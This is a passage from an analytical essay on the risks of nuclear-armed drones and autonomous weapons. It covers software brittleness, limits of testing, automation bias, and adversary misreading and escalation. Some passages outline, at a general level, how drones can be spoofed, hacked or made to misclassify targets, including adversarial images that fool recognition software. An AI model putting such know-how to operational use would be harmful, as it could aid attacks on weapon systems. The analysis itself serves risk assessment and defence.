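On 10 February 2007, American F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the model's first overseas deployment. At the international date line they lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications, according to Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general whose account Defense Industry Daily reprinted. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reports that the pilots tried rebooting, but nothing worked. They followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii.

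Time reported that the fighters' software had 1.7 million lines of code, none of which covered what the jets should do at the date line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* says the trigger may have been the longitude, which switches there from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east, rather than the date. It also notes that the Air Force refused to specify the cause. The number of aircraft is uncertain too, since iTnews gives twelve and Horowitz and colleagues give eight.

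Engineers call such software brittle because it works well in the conditions its designers planned for and fails abruptly outside them. Machine-learning software is also brittle in situations unlike any in its training data. The unplanned situation can be as ordinary as crossing the date line, which every flight from Hawaii to Japan does.

The F-22s were also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly caused others, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have serious accidents, because small faults combine in ways no designer foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

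His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts that moisture from a leaky seal shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

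The F-22 failure fits Perrow's theory only partly, because a single bug seems to have caused it, but it shows how coupling can make a backup fail too. The F-22 pilots could follow a tanker by sight, but a drone that lost its radio link at the date line would switch to its lost-link behaviour, which depends on the navigation system that had just failed.

Every fighter in the group also failed at the same place. Scharre points out that identical machines can all make the same mistake, whereas people in the same situation tend to make different ones. This weakens the case that a dozen hidden drones would give a state a secure second strike, since a flaw in their shared software could disable all twelve. An enemy who found the flaw before that state did would have a strong reason to keep it secret until a war.

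Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a government can't use it to estimate whether to expect a disaster in five years or in five hundred. Airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, but they have become extremely safe, partly because millions of ordinary flights gave engineers chances to find faults. A small nuclear force would give engineers far fewer flights to learn from, and none in a nuclear war.

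### Why tests cannot settle the matter

Suppose an air force wants to be 95% confident that its drones' software fails dangerously less than once in a million flight hours. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The drones would have to fly about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Twelve drones in the air all year fly about 105,000 hours, so the test would take more than 28 years. In principle, any important change to the software would restart the test.

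Some faults take even longer to appear. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 over the Indian Ocean twice pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring 119 of the 315 people aboard. The flight computers had acted on bursts of false data from a sensor unit. Investigators knew of no other case in some 28 million flight hours by airliners with the same design. The dozen drones would need about 266 years to fly that many hours.

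Peacetime tests can't fully reproduce wartime conditions such as heavy jamming, destroyed satellites, nuclear explosions and secret enemy defences. Engineers can simulate these conditions, but SIPRI notes that simulated data are limited by the model that produces them. If the designers did not think of a condition, they probably left it out of both the software and the simulation.

Careful engineering can reduce software errors. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, according to Horowitz and colleagues, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, compared with more than 20 million in the F-35 fighter. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of bugs. Such a proof would not have prevented the F-22 failures if the specification had omitted the date line. A nuclear-armed drone with short, simple software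 would be easier to check than a fighter, which is a good reason not to give it complex methods of evading defences or finding targets.

Machine perception has improved since 2021, when Hruby and Miller wrote that algorithms still had trouble identifying objects reliably and planning routes without satellite navigation. In Ukraine, some attack drones now steer themselves for the last part of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target. A 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that this raised their hit rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, largely because jamming no longer mattered then.

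A miss rate of 20 to 30% is a great success for a cheap drone, but a nuclear force could not accept it. The figure is also weak evidence of how often software picks the wrong target by itself, because a person picks the target in these attacks.

Vehicles that must navigate around others on their own still have basic failures. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one robotic boat stalled, and another struck it and vaulted over its deck. Software failures and human mistakes both contributed. The collision is weak evidence about a mature system, because the boats were prototypes and tests are meant to find such faults. But it happened in friendly waters, with nobody trying to deceive the boats.

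### Supervisors who trust the machine

Having a person approve every important step may not be enough for a state to catch software errors. The American Patriot air-defence system required this approval during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it still shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 24 March a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system that identifies friendly aircraft should have caught the mistake, but it failed, as it often had in training. The human operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot, which killed the Tornado's two crew members.

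Commanders then ordered the batteries to stay on standby. On 2 April a battery's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in automatic-fire mode and launched at once. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

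Horowitz and colleagues say people kept the final authority to fire in both cases. That is clearly true of the Tornado, but in the second shooting, according to Scharre, the operator did not know or had forgotten that switching to "ready" amounted to an order to fire. Formal authority is a weak safeguard if the person who holds it doesn't understand what the machine will do next.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence points against it. Army investigators found a culture among Patriot crews of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and colleagues also describe flight simulator experiments in which people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems that the machine did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger.

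The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Two of its 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot batteries, so the system had millions of chances to make such a mistake and did so twice. The software and supervisors of a drone on constant patrol would also have a very large number of chances to make a mistake.

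The supervisor of a nuclear-armed drone might be even more prone to automation bias than a Patriot crew, after hundreds of quiet patrols in which the computer was right every time. The supervisor also sees only the data the drone sends, so if its navigation has drifted, the map may show a normal flight while the drone is somewhere else.

A Patriot operator may have only seconds to decide, but a drone that strays from its route may take an hour to reach a border, which gives a supervisor time to ask a radar station where it really is. This advantage of slow vehicles shrinks if the drone is already waiting near the enemy's coast.

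Better displays can also help. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported missile launches to Stanislav Petrov when its satellites had detected only flashes. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that machines should report what they measured and leave the interpretation to people, which would slow decisions. A drone's display could show each navigation source separately, so that a supervisor notices when their readings differ.

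### Deception, tampering and capture

A weapon has enemies who look for ways to make it fail, whereas the people who run an airliner or a power station generally all want it to work. Enemies can mislead a weapon's navigation with false signals, feed its sensors misleading images or sounds, break in through its communications, tamper with it on the ground, or capture it.

False navigation signals are a proven danger. Hruby and Miller note that false satellite positions can change a drone's flight path. Encrypted military signals are harder to imitate than civilian ones. Inertial sensors do not depend on outside signals, but their errors grow over a long flight.

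Software that recognises objects can be deceived. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers made image-recognition programs mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a model turtle for a rifle, using changes that a person would hardly notice. These experiments are several years old and used civilian programs, so they do not provide an error rate for a modern weapon. Enemies would have a strong motive to find similar tricks to use against a weapon that chose its own targets.

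An enemy can also exploit software that works as intended. If a vehicle always turns away from sonar, an enemy who learns this could use sonar to steer it off its route. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. Varying the vehicle's responses would make it harder to exploit, but also harder for its own commanders to predict.

Intruders can sometimes get into a system without a radio link. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in an Iranian plant that was not connected to the internet. In 2011 a virus infected computers at the Nevada air base from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. The Air Force called it a nuisance and said it had not reached the flight controls. The two cases suggest that separating critical computers from others helps, but a determined attacker may still reach them.

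Attackers could also get in through maintenance equipment and purchased parts. Tamburrini adds that modernising nuclear forces tends to create more openings, because each new computer function adds software that could contain a flaw. He also expected machine learning to automate much of the slow, skilled work of finding flaws and building attacks, and AI tools now do a good part of it. These tools can also help defenders, provided they find and repair the flaw first.

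Hackers could also attack the computers on crewed bombers, but the crew can notice a problem and switch off the faulty system or cut its power by hand. Horowitz and colleagues see the loss of this physical access as the particular cyber weakness of uninhabited vehicles.

### The drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone flown from Afghanistan. Iranian television showed an aircraft that looked mostly intact, though drapery hid its underside.

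Iranian officials said that their electronic warfare specialists had brought the drone down. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the team had misled its navigation system so that it landed in Iran as if at its own base. American officials said that the operators had lost control because of a malfunction. Iran may also have disrupted the drone's signals without taking control of it, and a fault in the drone's automatic response may then have brought it down.

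The drone's condition fits a controlled landing better than a high-speed crash. But a stable aircraft without power can glide down and land on its belly, which would also explain why Iran covered the underside. Iran, which had good reason to boast, never published technical proof of its claim. The United States had good reason to deny that an enemy had hijacked a secret aircraft.

A malfunction, perhaps with some jamming, seems more likely than a complete takeover, because it requires less of Iran's engineers and the drone's encrypted systems would have been hard to deceive. The public evidence does not rule out the Iranian account. In any of these cases, if the drone had been carrying a nuclear warhead, an adversary would have obtained it.

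### The radio link helps both sides

A live radio link lets supervisors see that a drone has strayed, correct its route and order it home, but it also gives hackers a possible way in. Engineers can block this route by cutting the link during the patrol and leaving the drone to follow its program. Horowitz and colleagues point out that other routes for hacking remain and that the state can no longer recall the weapon.

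Even with the link cut, an enemy could have tampered with the drone before take-off, and could still send it false navigation signals or recover it after a crash. Nobody would be watching for signs of any of this. An intruder who had planted malware in advance might even prefer a drone that its owners could not contact.

Between these extremes, engineers can restrict what the link can do. The drone might accept only a few short, encrypted commands, such as "return to base", and be unable to receive new targets or new software in flight. An intruder who broke the encryption could send the drone home, which would weaken deterrence but would not start a war. However, commanders could not redirect the drone when circumstances changed.

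A restricted communications link looks safer than none for a weapon on patrol in peacetime. Breaking in through a well-encrypted link is difficult and may never happen, while a weapon without a link is unsupervised on every flight. A state that expects heavy jamming at the start of a war may still choose to have no link, because its drones would then have to work without one anyway. States have less choice with underwater vehicles, because radio signals hardly reach them.

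### Could a hacker set two states against each other?

Counting the obstacles to catalytic escalation through a hijacked nuclear-armed drone supports the view of Horowitz and colleagues that it is one of the less likely dangers. At least six things would have to go wrong:

1. The attacker gets into the drone's systems.
2. The attacker gains enough control to steer it to a target.
3. The owner fails to notice, or fails to regain control or shoot the drone down in time.
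4. The warhead's code lock opens.
5. The warhead's sensors register the conditions of a genuine attack.
6. The victim blames the owner and retaliates before learning the truth.

If each of these had a one-in-ten chance and all were independent, the whole sequence would have a one-in-a-million chance per attempt. These figures are invented, since nobody has data on such attacks, but they show why the number of safeguards matters and how much depends on the failures being independent. If one corrupt engineer had a one-in-ten chance of causing the first three failures together, the overall chance would rise to one in ten thousand.

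Keeping the warhead's safeguards physically separate from the flight computer is one of the most useful precautions, because an intruder who took control of the drone still could not unlock the warhead unless the drone carried the code.

Motive is another obstacle. The intelligence services of major powers are the attackers most likely to have the skill, but their governments would risk nuclear retaliation if investigators traced the attack, and fallout and economic collapse if it worked. A terrorist group might care less about the consequences but would find the technical work much harder, unless an insider helped.

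An attacker could cause a crisis more easily than a nuclear explosion. To send a nuclear-armed drone across a border, the attacker would not have to unlock the warhead, and might not even have to take control of the aircraft if false navigation signals could push it off course. The country that owned the drone would then have to persuade its adversary that someone else had interfered with the flight, probably before investigators could prove it.

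## How an adversary could misread them

A radar operator who detects an unknown aircraft near the border at first knows little more than its speed, height and direction. Commanders then have to judge whether it is armed, whether the warhead is nuclear, whether it is patrolling or attacking, and whether its course was ordered or caused by a fault. A drone has no crew to explain what it is doing, so a fault is much harder to recognise. Shooting one down also kills no crew, so the loss tends to provoke less anger. But this makes people readier to shoot, which is dangerous if the drone carries a nuclear weapon.

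### What an observer can tell

Weapons are hard to see from a distance. A stealth aircraft carries its bombs inside, and a reconnaissance drone can look much like an armed one. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, but did not announce until April that the drone had carried explosives. Crewed bombers pose much the same problem, because they also look the same whether loaded or empty.

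Nuclear warheads are even harder to recognise. They give off some radiation, but the air absorbs it and the signal fades quickly with distance. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested detectors on a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. A detector on a helicopter could pick up the warhead's neutrons only within tens of metres.

Observers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the aircraft's home base stores nuclear weapons. They also know that no country has announced nuclear patrols by drones, so a drone in the air today is almost certainly not carrying nuclear weapons. Once a state started such patrols, its adversaries could no longer assume this about any similar drone it flew.

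An observer can tell a patrol from an attack by waiting to see whether the aircraft turns back, but a drone may circle for much longer than a crewed bomber before it does. If the drone patrols close to its targets, an attack might look like an ordinary patrol until the last few minutes. Unlike a patrolling drone, Poseidon is not meant to return, so a navy that detected one far from Russia's test areas would have good reason to suspect an attack, unless Russia routinely left the weapons waiting at sea.

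An onboard crew helps most when an observer suspects a fault. A lost pilot can answer the radio or, if it is broken, use the standard signals for intercepted aircraft, such as rocking the wings and following the fighter. The remote pilot of a Reaper can also talk to air traffic controllers through a radio on the drone, but only while the data link works. If a broken link sent the drone astray, the pilot can't use that radio to explain what happened.

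Even a crewed aircraft can be misread. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter intercepted a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigation error. The fighter pilot fired warning bursts from his cannon, but the shells were not tracers, which glow in flight, and the airliner's crew apparently never noticed them. The fighter then shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people aboard.

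### How officers judged an intruder

In 2017 the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used a wargame to test how people with military experience would respond to an intruding aircraft with or without a pilot (*Remote Controlled Restraint*, doctoral thesis, 2019). Seven teams had to defend an airbase in Dakastan, a fictional American ally. An attack aircraft from neighbouring Katunia was heading for the base and would arrive in 30 minutes. It had flown low over military posts and did not answer the radio. Three teams read that it was a Su-25 jet with a pilot, and four that it was a CH-4 drone.

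All three teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, wondering whether the pilot was lost, had a broken radio or was defecting. The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume hostile intent, and one player called the flight a "unilateral attack" moments after reading about it. Only one of these teams discussed whether the drone might be lost or malfunctioning.

Accident rates suggest that the players were wrong to give the benefit of the doubt to a stray jet rather than a stray drone. American drones have more serious mishaps per flight hour than crewed aircraft, so a fault is at least as plausible an explanation for a stray drone as for a stray jet. The players were right to rule out a defecting pilot in the drone's case, but that leaves a fault as one of the few innocent explanations.

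The teams also gave the drone fewer chances to leave than they gave the jet. Two of the three teams facing the jet planned to fire warning shots before escalating further, and the third planned to escort it for as long as necessary. A fighter pilot on one of the drone teams pointed out that warning shots would have little effect with nobody aboard to see them. That team planned to go straight from interception to shooting the drone down.

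Lin-Greenberg surveyed 78 military officers about a similar case. In the scenario, an armed aircraft, either a Su-25 jet or an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone, flew closer to a coalition base than on five earlier flights. About 51% of officers would have shot down the drone, compared with 10% for the jet. Among 303 members of the American public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

### Why the same sighting means more in a crisis

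Bayes' rule shows how much a sighting should change an observer's estimate of the chance of an attack. The observer starts with the odds before the sighting and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the sighting is if an attack is under way than if it isn't:

odds after the sighting = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a drone of a type known to carry nuclear weapons leaves its usual patrol area and heads for the coast, and that this move is 20 times more likely during an attack than at other times. On a quiet day, an observer puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. The sighting raises the odds to 20 to 999, a chance of about 2%. In a crisis, the observer might start from 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9. The same sighting then raises the odds to 20 to 9, a chance of about 69%.

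The table adds two variations. In one, the drone's remote pilot radios an explanation that is five times as likely if there is no attack as if there is one, which cuts the combined ratio to 4. In the other, the observer sees a second drone do the same thing and treats it as independent evidence, which raises the ratio to 400. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

| Chance of attack before the sighting | After one sighting | After one sighting and a radio explanation | After two independent sightings |
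|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.4% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 4% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 31% | 98% |

In the crisis, a believable explanation lowers the probability that a sighting is an attack from 69% to 31%. An observer can't get an explanation from a drone that has lost its link, so the probability stays at 69%. Nearly one in three of these unexplained sightings would still be a false alarm, and a government that answered every one with a nuclear strike would eventually start a war because of a malfunction.

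The two-drone column is the easiest to misuse. Its figures are valid only if the two sightings are independent. If a single bug or jamming signal sent both drones off course, the second sighting adds almost no evidence of an attack. An observer who missed this would be 98% sure of an attack when 69% would be more accurate.

The likelihood ratio can also change with circumstances. If a state flies drones near a border every day, sightings are common even without an attack, so each one is weaker evidence of an attack. If the ratio fell from 20 to 4, the crisis figure would again be 31%. Regular patrols therefore reduce false alarms, but they also make it easier to hide a real attack, because its first wave could look like the usual patrol.

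Leaders do not calculate like this in a crisis, and nobody can measure the starting odds, but their effect is visible in real warnings. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Relations with the West were fairly good at the time, which gave Yeltsin a reason to doubt the warning. A similar track would have been harder to dismiss during a war.

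### Why dual-capable vehicles are the worst case

Owners of dual-capable vehicles use them for ordinary missions, so observers see them often, and any one of them might be carrying a nuclear warhead. By contrast, an observer who sees a nuclear-only weapon knows how much is at stake, and its owner has a strong reason to keep it away from borders. A purely conventional drone can do only limited damage if an observer misjudges it.

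Poland faced a similar problem on 20 November 2026, when two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down on its territory. According to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026), the Polish prime minister thought it was probably a provocation timed to coincide with European military exercises in the country. The missiles were apparently Kh-101s, the type named in Vivdych's *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (2026). The Kh-101 is a conventional cruise missile that looks nearly identical to its nuclear variant, the Kh-102.

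Russia has fired Kh-101s at Ukraine for years, and nobody seems to have mistaken them for a nuclear attack. Russia has never used the nuclear version, so anyone tracking one of these missiles has very good reason to assume it is conventional. That record would be a much poorer guide in a direct war between Russia and NATO. Defenders might then respond to a conventional missile as if it were nuclear, or treat a nuclear missile as part of another conventional raid.

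A nuclear-armed drone might also be shot down by people who did not know what it carried. An air-defence crew used to destroying surveillance drones could take it for one and bring it down over a city, scattering plutonium there. The drone's owner would then have to decide whether the crew had made a mistake or had deliberately attacked its nuclear forces.

An aircraft that can fly with or without pilots makes this even harder. If the United States used the reported option to fly the B-21 without a crew, crewed and uncrewed B-21s would look the same on radar. An adversary might kill two pilots by firing on an aircraft it thought was empty, or let an armed drone through for fear of killing pilots.

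### A missile into Pakistan and drones over Poland

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistani radars tracked it flying towards an Indian test range and then turning sharply towards the border. It crossed at up to three times the speed of sound, travelled about 124 km into Pakistan and hit the ground near Mian Channu within about four minutes. It carried no live warhead, and nobody died. India did not name the missile, but it was widely reported to be a BrahMos. India treats this cruise missile as conventional, though some outsiders consider it able to carry a nuclear warhead.

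India gave no public explanation for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it announced that an inquiry had found officers at fault for departing from procedure, and India dismissed three of them. Pakistan complained that India had not used the military hotline to warn it. According to press reports, Pakistan prepared a similar missile to strike back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong.

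Pakistan had good reasons to suspect an accident. India had launched only one missile, which hit nothing of military value, and the two countries were not in a crisis. In terms of the Bayes example, the odds of an attack were low before the launch, and a single missile did not raise them much. They would have been far higher three years earlier, in February 2019, when Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot and, as Lin-Greenberg recounts, India's national security adviser reportedly threatened missile strikes. An accidental launch that week would have looked like one of those strikes.

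The missile was a delivery vehicle with a short flight, so Pakistan had no time to respond before it landed. An observer usually has longer to respond to a stray drone. ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026) describes a Russian drone that entered Polish airspace on the night of 23 November 2026, during an attack on Ukraine. According to Vivdych, Poland's military authorised its forces to shoot the drone down but held fire when it turned east.

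Even with more time, a state cannot always tell what the owner intended. On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland over several hours, some of them from Belarus. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four. Polish leaders said that Russia had sent the drones deliberately, and Germany's defence minister agreed. Russia's defence ministry said that it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had pushed the drones off course. US President Donald Trump said it might have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly rejected that.

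The number of drones is the best argument that the incursion was deliberate. Single drones had strayed into Poland before, but never so many in one night. However, Ukrainian jamming had already pushed many Russian drones into Belarus, so it could also have diverted several into Poland at once. Many of the drones were Gerberas, which are cheap decoys. They would suit a test of Polish defences, but Russia also sends them into Ukraine in large numbers. A deliberate probe seems more likely than an accident, but the public evidence does not prove it.

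Neither side treated the incident as the start of a war. Poland asked to consult its allies under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, the clause for members that feel threatened, and NATO strengthened its air defences in the east. The drones killed nobody and no one thought they were nuclear, which helps explain the restraint. If one had belonged to a type known to carry nuclear weapons, Poland's allies would have had to argue about Russia's intentions while that drone was still in the air.

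Observers sometimes do not know whose drone they are looking at. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that a drone briefly entered Latvia from the east on 27 November 2026. Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which came back without identifying the intruder's origin. Estonia sounded an alert the same morning, while the governor of Russia's neighbouring Leningrad region reported a Ukrainian drone attack. A drone found in the Baltic states may therefore be Russian or Ukrainian, and a government could blame the wrong country.

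### Less anger when nobody dies

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters (The Week, *Trump says he called off Iran strikes*). An Iranian commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said his forces had warned the drone several times. He added that an American spy plane with around 35 people aboard was flying nearby and that Iran had chosen to spare it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

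Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian targets but called them off, by his own account, ten minutes before they were due. He said a general had told him 150 people would die, which Trump called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

Both governments' statements support the idea that losing an uncrewed aircraft provokes less anger. But the loss of one unarmed drone still brought the two countries very close to an exchange of fire. A timeline by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) quotes an official as saying that planes were in the air and ships in position when the order to stop came.

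A closer comparison comes from 2015, when Turkey shot down two Russian aircraft within weeks. In October it destroyed a drone that had strayed across its border, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet in November, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria and imposed sanctions on Turkey. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was far more valuable and Russia could deny owning the drone. But Russia could deny owning it because there was no captured or dead pilot.

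Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this effect remote-controlled restraint and tests it with a second scenario played by the same 28 people. Each team played American planners who had 30 minutes to recommend a response after Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

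All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes on Katunia, and two of them also planned to send in troops to recover the bodies. An Army colonel on one of these teams said, "The gloves are off." None of the four drone teams recommended strikes. One agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," and the teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

Seven teams are too few for a precise estimate, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, a random draw would have put all three teams inclined to strike in the crewed-aircraft group only once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

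A 2016 survey experiment found a similar pattern among the public. In the experiment, described in CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, 259 Americans answered questions about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The table compares the results with Lin-Greenberg's.

| Question | Participants | With a drone | With a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
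| Strike after losing the aircraft? | 7 wargame teams | 0 of 4 teams | 3 of 3 teams |
| Shoot down the rival's next aircraft after losing one? | 259 members of the US public | 23% | 64% |
| Airstrike on the missile site after a strong rival shoots the aircraft down? | US public, about 200 per version | 6% | 24% if the pilot died, 15% if rescued |
| Shoot down a rival's aircraft in disputed territory? | 259 members of the US public | 72% | 45% |
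| Shoot down an armed intruder near a base? | 78 officers | 51% | 10% |

The effect may not be the same everywhere. CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India, whose answers differed less between drones and crewed aircraft. The difference was not statistically significant for either shooting down a rival's aircraft or escalating after a loss. The Indian participants were also much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. They may have been thinking of Kashmir, as CNAS suggests. Their answers count against the restraint argument, because India and Pakistan, its main rival in Kashmir, both have nuclear weapons.

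### More drones sent and more shot down

But governments may also take risks with drones that they would not take with people. In the CNAS survey, about 52% of Americans would send drones into disputed territory when there was an even chance of losing them, compared with about 42% for crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg calls this "moral hazard" in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article on his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*. Leaders may enter more confrontations if they expect to lose little.

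In a review of the book, Amer Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into an estimate of total violence. The CNAS figures can be roughly combined by treating the share who approved of each step as its probability. The chance that a state sends a drone, its rival shoots it down and the first state escalates is then 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23, or about 9%. For crewed aircraft it is 0.42 × 0.45 × 0.64, or about 12%.

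So drones are somewhat safer on this measure, but only if states have the same number of occasions to use them. If cheap drones gave states one and a half times as many occasions, the advantage would disappear. Survey answers are a poor substitute for government decisions, and the calculation is useful mainly for showing that the total could rise or fall.

The shootdown of a nuclear-armed drone would be an emergency even if no one retaliated. The chance of a shootdown is 0.52 × 0.72, or about 37%, for drones and 0.42 × 0.45, or about 19%, for crewed aircraft. The same habits that make conventional drones slightly less likely to widen a conflict would roughly double the number of nuclear-armed aircraft shot down.

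Real encounters show the same readiness to act aggressively towards drones. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper over the Black Sea, and one of them struck its propeller, forcing the operators to bring the drone down in the water. CNAS (2024) notes that the fighter's behaviour would have broken the two countries' agreement on incidents at sea if the Reaper had had a crew. The United States protested and resumed its flights, but did not retaliate with force.

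In September 2025, NATO forces shot down Russian drones over Poland. When three Russian fighters entered Estonia that month, NATO intercepted them but did not shoot them down. But attempts to shoot down drones can also fail, as NATO fighters' did over Lithuania in November 2026, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). A failed attempt on a nuclear-armed drone could be worse than none, because the weapon would still be in the air when its owner learned that someone had fired on it.

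Drone incidents can also lead to fighting that puts people at risk. After Israel shot down the Iranian drone in February 2018, its air force attacked the vehicle in Syria from which Iranian operators had controlled it. Syrian air defences then shot down an Israeli F-16. Both crew members survived, but Israel responded with strikes that reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones across their border, and within days they were also firing missiles at each other's air bases. The drones were only one part of that conflict, but using them clearly did not prevent it from escalating.

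The RAND research institute's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame with a similar result. Players acted out a conventional conflict in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies, all of which used large numbers of autonomous systems. According to an account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, China first blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer on the advice of its AI, and the American players could see no point in it.

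China then turned to submarines and drones to stop Japanese shipping, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uninhabited aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down, apparently seeing little risk because nobody would die. Japan and the United States found this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, the first action in the game to kill anyone. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

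RAND's researchers still thought escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines take the losses. The trouble in the game arose because one side treated machines as safe targets and the other eventually responded by attacking people. A single wargame can't establish how often this would happen, but it does show that a series of small drone losses can add up to something a government will not tolerate, which an experiment about one shootdown could not detect.

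Newer studies have mostly addressed other questions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis with those of language models playing the same roles. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes randomised crisis games the center ran in early 2023 that varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. Neither study was designed to compare the loss of a drone with the loss of a crew.

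### Would restraint hold for a nuclear-armed drone?

Lin-Greenberg's participants gave emotional and practical reasons for restraint, and only the emotional ones carry over well to nuclear weapons. Nobody had died, so there was nobody to avenge, and this would be just as true if the drone had been nuclear-armed. The practical reason was that a Predator is cheap and losing it did little harm to American forces. One player called it "a mostly disposable asset", which would not describe an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon.

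Most teams of players thought that a downed Predator was not worth a raid into Katunia, but one officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft they could send in special forces or bomb the wreck, despite the high risk of escalation. A state whose nuclear weapon had crashed in a rival's territory would have a far stronger reason to do so. The rival would have just as strong a reason to reach it first, and soldiers from both sides might meet at the crash site.

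The owner might also see the shootdown as an attack on its ability to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that restraint could weaken if repeated losses reduced a state's military strength, and that states with small fleets would reach this point sooner. A country that relied on a dozen hidden drones would lose a twelfth of them with the first shootdown. In a crisis, its leaders might take this for the start of a campaign to disarm them and feel pressure to use the rest while they could.

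The observer's likely response is less clear. Knowing that a drone carried a nuclear weapon might make air-defence commanders hesitate, since shooting it down could spread plutonium over their own country and provoke the drone's owner. It might equally make them fire sooner, because waiting could let the drone destroy a city. No participant in the wargames and surveys on drone losses was asked to make this choice.

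In Lin-Greenberg's games, the teams spent most of their time on practical matters such as preventing further attacks, protecting their country's reputation and avoiding a wider war, and anger played a smaller part. The results are therefore good evidence that governments can respond calmly to the loss of an ordinary drone, but poor evidence that they would do so if the drone carried a nuclear weapon, because the weapon would change most of the considerations that kept the players calm.

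## Long journeys, recall and ending a war

A Poseidon launched at New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, would take about two days to arrive. If Russia and the United States agreed on the first day to stop fighting, the torpedo would still destroy the city after the war was over unless Russia could recall it. But a weapon that takes days to arrive is a poor choice for a surprise attack, and the delay may leave leaders time to change their minds. Russia could recall the torpedo only if a message could reach it while it was moving fast and deep under water.

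### How long the journey takes

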